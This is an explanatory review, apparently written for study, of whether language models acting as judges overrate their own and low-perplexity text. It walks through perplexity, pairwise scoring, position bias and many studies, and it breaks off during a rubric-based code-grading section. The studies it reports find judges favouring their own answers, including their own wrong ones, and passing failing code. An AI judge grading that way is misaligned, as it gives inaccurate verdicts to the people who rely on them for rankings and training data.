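# Preferences for low-perplexity and self-generated text in language models

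## What are perplexity and self-preference, and how are they measured?

Developers now routinely use language models to grade text. A model in this role, known as a judge, scores an answer or picks the better of two. People use its verdicts to rank competing models on leaderboards and to help choose training data for new models. Researchers have found that many judges have biases that human raters do not share. *Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above others' output of equal quality. *Familiarity bias* is a judge's tendency to overrate text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it. The two are hard to distinguish because a model can usually predict its own writing easily.

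### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which an example model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the system draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text.

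Training uses text that already exists. At each position the model produces its distribution, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the next word is "all", the example model's loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training adjusts the model's internal weights to lower the average loss over an enormous amount of text. After each prediction the model receives the true next token, whatever it predicted, so during this training its predictions never change the text it has to predict.

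A model with only this training is a base model, which continues documents. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain in *The Persona Selection Model* that a developer can already use it as a crude assistant by formatting the input as a dialogue and letting the model fill in the assistant's lines. Commercial assistants also go through post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into two stages. Instruction tuning uses the same prediction loss on a much narrower set of requests and good responses. Preference alignment then uses pairs of continuations, usually labeled by people as accepted or rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the accepted kind. Because post-training includes more prediction training, it is harder to attribute a bias to either pretraining or post-training.

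### Surprise and perplexity

The quantity that serves as the loss in training can also measure a finished text. Feed the text to a model one token at a time, and record the probability p that the model gave to each token that came next. For a text of n tokens:

surprise = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

perplexity = exp(surprise)

Surprise is also called negative log-likelihood, and its unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The negative logs are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39, which average 1.04 nats. The exponential of that average is the perplexity, about 2.83, so on average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens. The total surprise is divided by n, the number of tokens, because each extra token lowers the probability of the whole text, and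 long texts would otherwise always look improbable.

A text's perplexity depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Models may also split the same text into different tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that split text the same way. Even for a single model, the result depends on how the text is divided for evaluation. In Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, GPT-2 Large, an older model, has a perplexity of 19.44 on a standard test set cut into separate blocks, but 16.44 when the blocks overlap, which lets the model see more of the preceding text at most positions.

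Context matters even more for the short texts that judges read. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured the predictability of very short stories and at first scored each story without its writing prompt. The opening tokens of any story are hard to predict, because nothing yet indicates what it is about, and a short story has few later tokens to bring the average down. A study that scores short texts this way is therefore partly measuring length. One model's entire story was the word "Silence", which scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of about 490. To correct for this, they put the prompt in front of each story and averaged only over the story's own tokens. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, likewise computed the perplexity of answers with the user's question in place.

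A harder problem is that the companies behind closed models often do not reveal the probabilities needed to compute perplexity, which must cover every token in a text, even one the model did not write. Wataoka and colleagues could not get perplexities for GPT-4 or GPT-3.5-Turbo, so they ran extra tests on Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) covers twelve judges but has perplexities for only the nine with open weights. Researchers can also compute perplexity with a different model, but this can only show that a text is predictable to models in general, not to the particular judge being studied.

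A model's own output tends to have low perplexity because the model samples from its own distribution, so it mostly produces tokens it considers likely. Developers often strengthen this effect by lowering a setting called temperature. In the textbook example, lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises the top word's probability from 0.44 to 0.59. A judge that simply preferred predictable text would therefore appear to prefer its own output, even if it had no idea who wrote it.

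### Getting a verdict out of a judge

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described the three methods that most later work uses: a judge can compare two answers, grade a single answer, or grade with a reference solution. Wataoka and colleagues prefer pairwise comparison for studying bias, because the human judgments used as the standard are more consistent when people see both texts at once.

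In the pairwise version the prompt shows a question, a Response A and a Response B, and asks which is better. The researcher then looks at the probabilities the model gives to "A" and "B" as the next token and rescales them to sum to one:

score(A) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Suppose the model gives "A" a probability of 0.30 and "B" 0.10, with the rest spread over other tokens. The text in slot A scores 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. If we swap the two texts and ask again, and the same text scores 0.45 in slot B, its final score is the average, 0.60.

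The method doesn't require the model to follow instructions, so it also works on base models. Nik Khah and Bahreini ended their prompt with the unfinished sentence "The more creative response is Response" and read off the next letter. A model that cannot do the task will still produce two probabilities, so they first checked whether each judge preferred an intact story to the same words in random order.

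The alternative is to have the judge write its verdict. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had models answer "A", "B" or "tie". One method Soumik tested asks about each pair in both orders, keeps the verdict if the two answers agree and otherwise records a tie, as Zheng and colleagues had done before. Written verdicts work with closed models, but they don't show how close the call was, since a judge that gives "A" a probability of 0.51 and one that gives it 0.99 may both write "A".

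### Position bias

Researchers swap the answers' order because judges often favor one position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to choose between the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in 24%.

Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) show in *The Format is the Filter* how swapping the order of two texts separates a judge's real preference from its lean toward one slot. They score each verdict from −2 to +2, with positive scores favoring slot A. If q is the judge's real preference for a given text and b is its lean toward slot A, the average verdict is q + b when the text is in slot A and −q + b when it is in slot B. Half the difference between these averages is q, and half their sum is b. In their data, b was −0.33 for judges from DeepSeek and Qwen, a lean toward the second slot,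 and +0.89 for Nemotron. They also had judges compare thousands of responses with themselves, where the only sensible verdict is a tie. DeepSeek and Qwen returned a tie at least 95% of the time, and Nemotron 42% of the time.

The amount of position bias in current models varies with the model and the task. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far slot A's share of wins was from one half in 21 judges. The gap ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Soumik tested five models on pairs of identical responses and found the bias negligible. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 0.041 on the chat answers that Norman and colleagues used, but in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second slot both times in 794 of the 908 pairs where order affected its verdict. A study of self-preference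 therefore has to swap the order of responses in its own data, rather than rely on a low bias measured on another dataset.

Averaging over both orders can make a judge look impartial when it isn't comparing the texts. A judge that always answers "A" gives every text an average of exactly 0.5, so a finding of "no self-preference" from that judge means very little.

### Scoring one text at a time

Showing the judge one text at a time removes the two slots of a direct comparison. The judge might accept or reject the text, or rate it from 1 to 5 or from 0 to 100. Gondara and colleagues ran 15,406 answers through each of these formats. Judges using the 0 to 100 scale mostly stuck to multiples of five, and the scale was equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used levels. With accept or reject, at least two answers tied for the top score on more than three quarters of the questions. Such coarse scoring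 makes a small bias harder to detect. If a judge gives its own answer and a rival's answer a 4 each, the scores don't show a slight preference that would have decided a direct comparison.

Position bias can also affect judges that score one text at a time. Many single-text prompts list the possible scores with a description of each, which makes scoring a multiple-choice question. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) rearranged a five-option list so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time. On one set of summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time, while GPT-OSS-20B favored the first. Averaging over a few random orders removed most of the error for most of the models they tested.

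### From verdicts to self-preference

A judge that picks its own answer in 80% of pairs may be biased, or it may write better answers. Zheng and colleagues, who borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology for this bias, noted that a controlled test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality. Researchers therefore need an outside standard of quality, so that they can subtract real differences in quality from the judge's measured preference for its own answers.

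*Beyond the Surface* (2025) proposes taking the rate at which a judge picks its own answers and subtracting the rate at which an unbiased "gold" judge picks those same answers. Wataoka and colleagues use human votes and compare two rates of agreement:

bias = P(judge picks its own answer, given that humans did) − P(judge picks the rival's answer, given that humans did)

If a judge agrees with human voters 90% of the time when they prefer its answer and 70% of the time when they prefer the rival's, the bias is 0.20. A bias of zero means the judge agrees with them equally often in both cases. Either measure is only as good as its standard, and if that standard is human votes, anything the voters overrate becomes part of the baseline.

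### Three meanings of "preference"

So far "preference" has meant a model's judgment of text it is given. The word can also describe a tendency in what the model writes. A model that opens half its stories with a storm favors storms in this sense, even if it was never asked to choose between openings. One kind of preference can change without the other changing much. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of models through post-training and found that the models' writing became clearly more predictable, while their judgments barely shifted toward predictable text.

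A preference over outcomes is a disposition to choose outputs for their effects on the world. For example, a model whose published forecasts move a market would have such a preference if it picked a forecast because publishing it would make the market easier to predict. A model can pick the more predictable of two finished stories without having this kind of preference, since its choice doesn't change either story.

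The distinction matters because some people think a pure predictor has no preferences over outcomes. Marks and colleagues describe a similar view, in which the underlying model is a simulation engine with no goals of its own. Judges that favor predictable text at first seem to contradict this view, as if training on prediction had made the model prefer a predictable world.

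## Do models acting as judges overrate their own text?

Zheng and colleagues described self-enhancement bias in 2023. Liu, Moosavi and Lin published *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* the same year, and some researchers still call the bias narcissism. Early tests mostly measured how often a judge picked its own answer, or how much higher it scored its own answers than other models' answers.

In raw scores, some recent models still look very biased for or against their own work. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the average scores that ten judges gave to their own work and to other models' work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 points higher, while Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored theirs 0.67 and 0.90 points lower. But when Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the work and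 the strictness of each judge, the self-preference disappeared on three of the four grading criteria, according to Żatuchin's summary in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026).

### GPT-4 and the human voters

Wataoka and colleagues tried to account for quality by comparing judges with people. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users ask a question and vote on the answers of two models. Eight of those models then judged pairs that included one of their own answers. GPT-4's verdicts came out like this:

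| | GPT-4 chose its own answer | GPT-4 chose the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Voters preferred GPT-4's answer | 1,852 | 108 |
| Voters preferred the rival's answer | 160 | 118 |

GPT-4 agreed with the voters in 94.5% of the pairs where they preferred its answer (1,852 of 1,960), but in about 42% of the pairs where they preferred the other model's (118 of 278). Its bias score is the difference, 0.52. Vicuna-13B and Koala-13B also scored clearly above zero. The other five judges scored fairly close to zero, and three of those scored below zero.

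In one of the 160 pairs where GPT-4 preferred its own answer and the voters disagreed, a user had asked for a list of blue items. GPT-3.5-Turbo listed some, while GPT-4 first explained that a language model can't see physical objects and then gave its list. Both answers are fine, and which is better is partly a matter of taste.

An unbiased judge could also get a score of 0.52. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 95 of 100 pairs, and the voters and the judge each pick the better answer 90% of the time. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent of each other and of who wrote the answers. The voters will then prefer GPT-4's answer in 86 pairs, and the judge will agree with them in 77 of those, or 90%. In the other 14 pairs, the voters prefer the rival's answer, and the judge agrees in only 5, or 36%. The bias score is 0.54, even though the judge is unbiased, because on average 9.5 of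 the 14 votes against GPT-4 are mistakes, and the judge repeats few of them.

A judge with only weak evidence about quality would also have a bias score above zero. When the evidence doesn't show which answer is better, the best guess is the one that looks like the usual winner, which in this data was GPT-4. A judge that always picked GPT-4's answer would get the maximum bias score of 1 and agree with the voters 87.6% of the time. GPT-4's actual verdicts agreed with the voters barely more often, 88.0% of the time.

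In the same counts, however, GPT-4 chose its own answer only 2.3 percentage points more often than the voters did. The voters chose it in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs (87.6%), and GPT-4 chose it in 2,012 (89.9%). GPT-4 disagreed with the voters in its own favor 160 times and against itself 108 times, an imbalance larger than chance would usually produce. But a judge that was more accurate than the voters would also choose the stronger model more often than they do. In the example above, a judge that never made mistakes would pick GPT-4's answer 95 times, compared with 86 for the voters. So GPT-4 may have been biased, but we can't tell from these votes, and 0.52 is not a good estimate of how biased it was.

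### Earned and unearned self-preference

The problem is easier when questions have right answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used 500 math problems, multiple-choice questions from the knowledge benchmark MMLU, and programming tasks that can be checked by running the code. Eleven judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the tiny Llama-3.2-1B to GPT-4o, so the results are comparable across judges.

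The most useful cases are the ones where exactly one of the two answers is correct. If the judge picks its own correct answer, its self-preference is earned. If it picks its own incorrect answer over a correct one, its self-preference is unearned. Chen and colleagues call these "legitimate" and "harmful", and they measure them like this:

earned share = times it chose its own correct answer / times it chose its own answer

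unearned rate = times it chose its own incorrect answer / times its own answer was incorrect and the rival's correct

Qwen2.5-72B, the best of the judges, had an earned share of 96.57% on the math problems but an unearned rate of 86%. Both can be high because the earned share is a fraction of the judge's votes for itself, while the unearned rate is a fraction of the cases where it was wrong. For example, out of 100 problems that only one of the two models got right, a judge might be right on 95 and wrong on 5. If it picks its own answer on 94 of the 95 and on 4 of the 5, then 94 of its 98 votes for itself (96%) are earned, but it also voted for itself in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

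Strong models vote for their own answers mostly because those answers are right. Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately (correlations of 0.71 to 0.90 across the three sets of tasks) and voted for themselves more often (0.77 to 0.82). But when strong models got a problem wrong, they tended to be more likely than weak models to vote for their own wrong answer, especially on the math and knowledge questions.

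Qwen2.5-72B voted for itself in 55% of all math comparisons, and Chen and colleagues point out that its unearned rate, 86%, is much higher. The comparison is a bit unfair because the 55% includes problems that both models got right. The sensible verdict on those is a tie, which doesn't count as Qwen voting for itself.

A judge could also show unearned self-preference because it repeats its own mistakes, even if it doesn't favor its own text as such. A model that makes a mistake while solving a problem will probably make the same mistake while grading it, and then pick the answer that matches its own calculation. Reasoning in writing before the verdict should help, since it gives the judge another chance to find the mistake. Chen and colleagues found that the unearned rate fell when judges reasoned step by step, and was lowest for judges with extra training in long reasoning. If shared mistakes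 are the explanation, though, a judge should be just as likely to pick a wrong answer from another model that made the same mistake.

### A panel of other models as the standard

Most of the text that judges evaluate has no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* used a panel of three models as its "gold" judge: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The judges being tested came from other model families. They compared answers to general requests, translations from German, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions.

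Judged against the panel's picks, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct underrated its own answers in one comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, while the panel picked them 54.5% of the time. Llama picked Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so comparing the two models without the panel would suggest that each slightly favored itself.

Smaller models had much higher scores. When Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B judged each other's answers, the smaller model overrated itself by 21.6 points and the larger one by only 0.4. Among Qwen models that were each paired with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the score was 41.7 points for the smallest, which has half a billion parameters, and 2.1 for the one with 14 billion. *Beyond the Surface* concludes that larger models have less self-preference.

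I would be cautious about that conclusion, if this were a matter of taste, but there is arithmetic behind the doubt.

A judge that can't tell two answers apart will pick its own about half the time. If its answers are better only 8% of the time, it will overrate itself by 42 percentage points by guessing. The smallest Qwen model overrated itself by almost exactly that much when its answers were compared with those of a rival more than a hundred times its size. The same problem affects the comparison between base models and assistants. Llama-3.1-8B overrated itself by 25.6 points before post-training and 0.2 after, but post-training may simply have made it a better judge.

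On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel's verdicts matched theirs 74% of the time. The panel gave the stronger model an overall win rate of 66%, while people gave it 63%. With an error of three points, a bias score of one or two points is weak evidence of bias.

*Beyond the Surface* also tested whether style matters, by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same style before the judge saw them. With an "attractive" style, the score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 and that of Llama-3.1-70B from 3.3 to 1.4. With a humorous style, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 8.4 to 5.9 and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from 2.0 to 1.2. These reductions of 30% to 61% show that much of the judges' preference came from wording. The rest may come from the content of the answers or from plain errors of judgment. Similar training also seems to lower the scores. After training on the same set of conversations,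 Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B scored 2.1 and 1.1, while the versions that their developers had trained on different data scored 6.1 and 7.6.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a way to separate self-preference from bad judging. They start from a question where the judge's answer is worse than a rival's, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own answer anyway. Then they look for other models whose answers to the same question also lost to that rival. They put one of these answers in the place of the judge's own and ask the judge again. If several models qualify, they average the results. The judge's self-preference is the difference between the two votes:

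excess = P(vote for its own worse answer) − P(vote for another model's worse answer)

For example, say a judge got a math problem wrong and GPT-4o got it right. The judge gives its own answer a 45% chance of being the better one. Two other models also got the problem wrong, and the judge gives their answers 40% and 36%. Those average 38%, so the excess for its own answer is 7 points. The other 38 points don't depend on who wrote the answer, because the judge would have made that error anyway. A paired t-test over many questions shows whether the average excess is reliably above zero.

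Roytburg and colleagues used this baseline to repeat the experiments of four earlier papers, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*. In most cases the self-preference shrank a lot. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, Gemma-2-9b voted for its own worse answers 43.5% of the time, which was 22.9 points above the baseline. Llama-3.1-8B did so 39.1% of the time, 6.8 points above the baseline. On QuALITY, a reading comprehension test, Qwen2.5-7B's rate was 30.0%, which was 6.5 points below the baseline, so it voted for wrong answers more often when they came from other models than when they were its own. In a repeat of an experiment by Panickssery and colleagues on news summaries, GPT-4's rate was 49.2%, which was 17.8 points below the baseline.

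The results for Qwen models of different sizes reverse the earlier conclusion about size. Each judge compared its own AlpacaEval responses with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The middle column is the first column minus the excess.

| Judge | Vote for its own worse answer | Vote for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
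| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest model did no better than chance, whoever had written the answer. The largest made far fewer mistakes, but it was about twice as likely to vote for a worse answer when that answer was its own. Although larger judges make fewer mistakes overall, a larger share of those mistakes comes from real self-preference.

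The paper's two headline figures are easy to mix up, partly because their wording in the abstract differs from that in the rest of the text. Subtracting the baseline reduces unearned self-preference by 89.6% on average, leaving 10.4%. After the subtraction, 51% of results remain statistically significant. In the main results table, 28 of the 54 combinations of judge and dataset remain significant.

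The average drop makes the remaining bias look smaller than it is for some judges. Judges that are harder on their own answers have a negative excess and so a drop of more than 100%, which offsets the smaller drops of judges that keep much of their bias. On the MMLU knowledge questions, Llama-3.3-70B voted for its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time, with an excess of 23.3 points. Qwen2.5-72B did so 62.0% of the time, with an excess of 19.3 points. In both cases the excess was about a third of the original rate, although each result is based on fewer than 60 questions.

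One objection is that two answers can both be worse than a rival's without being equally bad. The judge's own answer might be nearly right and the substitute's badly wrong, so the judge should prefer its own. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by comparing how often the judges and their substitutes beat the same rivals overall, and the two rates had a correlation of 0.85. They also tried using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. If shared mistakes explained the preference, the judge should like both answers equally. The results were similar, though less precise. Excluding models from the judge's own family also made little difference. The objection still has some force for open-ended requests, where other language models decided which answers were worse and nobody measured by how much.

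The new baseline also weakens the case for using written reasoning to reduce self-preference. On the math problems, reasoning step by step lowered the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B voted for its own wrong answers from 32.9% to 16.2%, but its excess over the baseline was already below zero without reasoning. For two Qwen models, the excess rose with reasoning, from 9.4 to 18.9 points for the 7B model and from −2.8 to 18.4 points for the 14B model. Reasoning may make a judge more accurate overall while strengthening its preference for its own answers.

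### Disagreement in 2026

Other recent studies, using different controls, disagree on how common self-preference is and even on its direction. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no self-preference. They had four mid-tier models review corrections to their own drafts, and used a program to check whether each correction followed the instructions. The models accepted good corrections about as readily as a model that hadn't written the draft. The gap was −5.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7.

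This study can't rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, and most of the excesses that Roytburg and colleagues measured are smaller than that, so the two results are compatible. When the models rejected a good correction to their own draft, 97% of the reasons they gave were about supposed flaws in the correction. This is weak evidence about the cause, since a biased judge would probably also cite flaws.

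Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found bias both for and against judges' own answers. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro first graded the answers of 20 other models to 100 requests on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers to the same request as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then judged such pairs in both orders, and a vote for its own answer counted only if it chose that answer both times. As a baseline, the researchers measured how often the judge chose a given answer in both orders when neither answer was its own.

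Of the 20 judges, eight favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers and three had a bias close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −0.229.

Some of the negative scores mean little because four of the nine judges that favored others had baselines of about 0.11 or less. These judges rarely picked the same answer in both orders, even when neither answer was theirs. The standard for equal quality is also unreliable. The two graders differed by an average of 0.54 points per answer, more than twice the 0.25-point cutoff between "equal" and "unequal". People who sorted difficult cases by quality agreed with the automatic labels on 79.8% of pairs.

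A bigger problem is that the baseline uses only other models' answers, so it leaves out the judge's own style. Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes a judge's general preference for certain styles. But if LongCat's answers have some feature that most judges favor and the two graders don't reward, LongCat will favor it too, and the method will count this as self-preference. Testing for this would require showing LongCat's answers to other judges and checking whether they rate them just as highly.

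Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, did something close to this. They collected 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages, and people compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. For each judge they measured how much more it favored answers from its own model family than the people did, and then subtracted the same figure for six control judges from other families:

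self-preference = (judge − people) − (control judges − people)

If all these rates come from the same pairs, the human rate cancels out, leaving the judge's rate minus that of the control judges. The human labels therefore have almost no effect on this measure, so it matters less that only one person labeled each pair.

Nine of the twelve combinations of judge and related model showed self-preference, of 5.2 to 11.0 points. The effect was largest for overall quality and naturalness and smallest for safety, which fits the rubric study from earlier in 2026, where subjective criteria also produced more bias. But in only two of the combinations did a judge grade its own model's text. GPT-4o-mini favored its own answers by 10.0 points, while Llama-3.3-70B was 3.2 points harsher on its own answers than the control judges.

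Length could explain several of these results. GPT-4o-mini favored long answers more than any other judge did, and its own answers were the longest in all six languages where it wrote them. In English, the GPT answers came from GPT-4 and were the shortest on average, and GPT-4o-mini favored them 7.0 points less than the control judges did. GPT-5 was the only judge that favored long answers less than people did in English, and it favored GPT-4's short answers by 11.0 points. Length doesn't explain the results for Claude Sonnet 4, however. It favored long answers more than people did in six of the seven languages, but it also favored the answers of Claude 3 Opus by 6.3 points and those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6, and both models wrote some of the shorter answers in the collection.

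## Does low perplexity explain the bias?

According to the familiarity hypothesis, judges overrate their own text only because it is easy for them to predict. If so, self-preference would be just the most common case of a bias toward familiar text.

The hypothesis holds only if judges rate predictable text higher than people do, and if a judge scores its own text the same as other text that is equally predictable. Several studies support the first claim, mostly with older models. Evidence for the second is mixed, and the studies so far don't show that low perplexity causes the higher scores.

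### GPT-4 and news summaries

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, borrowed the idea of familiarity bias from psychology, where it refers to people liking things simply because they have met them before. They used a 2021 dataset in which experts had scored summaries of 100 news articles, 16 per article, for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The dataset is older than GPT-4, so GPT-4 had written none of the summaries. They had GPT-4 score them too, grouped the summaries by score, and averaged the perplexity of each group. These are the averages for coherence:

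| Coherence score | Perplexity of summaries with this score from GPT-4 | Perplexity of summaries with this score from experts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 |

Perplexity falls as scores rise in both columns, so the experts also gave slightly higher scores to more predictable summaries. But between scores of 2 and 5, it falls by 2.81 for GPT-4 and only 0.44 for the experts. The gap is smaller for relevance, where perplexity falls by 2.02 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for the experts, and it nearly disappears for fluency, where the figures are 1.44 and 1.32.

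Stricter grading by GPT-4 could explain only part of the difference between its scores and the experts'. If good summaries tend to be predictable and GPT-4 gives 5s only to the very best, its 5s will have lower perplexity than the experts' 5s without any bias. But a strict grader also gives low scores to decent summaries, so GPT-4's low-scoring groups should have lower perplexity than the experts' too. They have higher perplexity in eight of the ten comparisons for scores of 1 to 3, and the exceptions are a 1 for consistency and a 2 for fluency. Noise in the experts' scores could also flatten their trend, but the experts agreed with one another more (0.659 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than GPT-4 agreed with itself when it scored the same summaries repeatedly (0.587).

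GPT-4 even tended to score summaries higher when the source article had lower perplexity. Articles whose summaries it gave a 5 for coherence had an average perplexity of 6.51, compared with 8.32 for those whose summaries it gave a 2. For the experts' scores, the averages were nearly identical, at 7.63 and 7.67. A summary deserves no credit for having a predictable source, so this pattern is harder to explain as good judgment. It may not be a separate bias, though. Summaries of unusual articles are probably unusual themselves, and summaries of difficult articles may have been harder for GPT-4 to check against the source.

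All these perplexities come from text-davinci-003, an earlier OpenAI model that Stureborg and colleagues chose as the closest available match to GPT-4, so they don't measure how predictable the summaries were to GPT-4 itself.

### A score for likelihood bias

In the same year Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to measure the bias with one number. For each text they record two things:

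likelihood = log P(text, given the task and its input)

unfairness = judge's score − human score

They first rescale the scores so that the judge's scores and the human scores have the same mean and range. The bias score is the rank correlation between likelihood and unfairness across the dataset. Suppose people give two sentences a 4 each, while the judge gives the likelier one a 5 and the other a 3. The judge's unfairness is +1 for the likelier sentence and −1 for the other. If it did this consistently, its bias score would be close to 1.

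On sentences that models had written from structured data, GPT-3.5's bias score was 0.38 and Llama-2-13B's was 0.17. On corrections of ungrammatical sentences, the scores were 0.43 and 0.21.

On the sentences written from data, the bias was stronger for relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama) than for fluency (0.26 and 0.20). Ohi and colleagues suggest that likelihood is a reasonable guide to fluency, so a judge that follows it does little harm. Likelihood is a poorer guide to relevance, which depends on the data the sentence was supposed to convey. The results for summaries fit this explanation, since GPT-4 and the experts differed least on fluency.

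Two details of the method make the bias scores hard to interpret. GPT-3.5's probabilities weren't available, so its score uses Llama's. Its bias, the larger of the two, is therefore toward text that is likely under Llama. The formula also uses the probability of the whole text without dividing by its length, so short texts tend to count as likely, and the score partly reflects how length affects the judge's evaluations.

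Ohi and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. Their prompts included eight scored examples, normally chosen at random. When they chose eight texts that the judge had scored with a strong bias, and showed them with the human scores, Llama's bias on sentences generated from data fell from 0.17 to 0.02, and its agreement with people rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In that case the bias clearly wasn't an unavoidable result of how the model computes probabilities. The method worked less well elsewhere. GPT-3.5's bias on the same task fell only from 0.38 to 0.32, and Llama's bias on grammar fell only from 0.21 to 0.18.

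They thought that likelihood bias might explain self-preference, but left the question for later work.

### Own text and other models' text

Wataoka and colleagues studied that question using the Chatbot Arena votes. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference between the two answers' perplexities for the judge, then compared how often the judge and the human voters picked answer A in each group. If predictable answers are better, both should pick A more often as it becomes more predictable than B. If the judge's rate rises faster than the voters', the judge is giving predictability too much weight.

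Perplexity could be computed for six of the eight judges. As an answer's perplexity fell, four of them (Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-7B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12b) became more likely to favor it, and their rate rose faster than the human voters' rate. The other two, dolly-v2-12b and stablelm-tuned-alpha-7b, didn't show this pattern. Further tests on Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also found a stronger response to perplexity than the voters had. But the dataset has no votes on those models' own answers, so these tests can't show whether the models prefer their own text.

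Wataoka and colleagues then made the comparison that matters most for the hypothesis, between pairs that included one of the judge's own answers and pairs that didn't. For the four judges that fit the pattern, the two curves were similar. At a given difference in perplexity, a judge picked its own answer about as often as it picked another model's. All six judges also found their own answers more predictable on average. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference exists because models prefer familiar text.

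The data don't fully support that conclusion, because the comparison between a judge's own text and other text controls for perplexity but not quality. If a weak judge's answers are worse than other models' answers of the same perplexity, the judge would pick its own less often if it were unbiased, so picking both equally often would be a sign of self-preference.

One judge, Oasst-pythia-12b, also seems to conflict with the hypothesis. It overrated predictable answers and found its own more predictable, so it should have overrated itself, but its self-preference score was below zero. The score may be misleading, because the voters' mistakes can inflate it for a judge whose answers usually win and push it below zero for one whose answers usually lose.

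A larger gap is that the six judges don't include GPT-4, which had by far the highest self-preference score. The six were early open chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Wataoka and colleagues suggested a different explanation for GPT-4: when two answers are about equally good, it may pick the one that follows its own policies, such as stating its limits before answering. Such an answer is probably also predictable to GPT-4, so its perplexities alone might not have been enough to distinguish the two explanations.

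### Code, instructions and medical advice

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested the hypothesis on much newer models. Its judges see one output and one requirement at a time, and decide whether the output meets the requirement. In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each requirement is a test that the code must pass, so running the code gives the right verdict. The study looks only at requirements that an output fails, and counts how often the judge passes it anyway:

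ratio = rate of false passes for the judge's own output / average rate for models from other families

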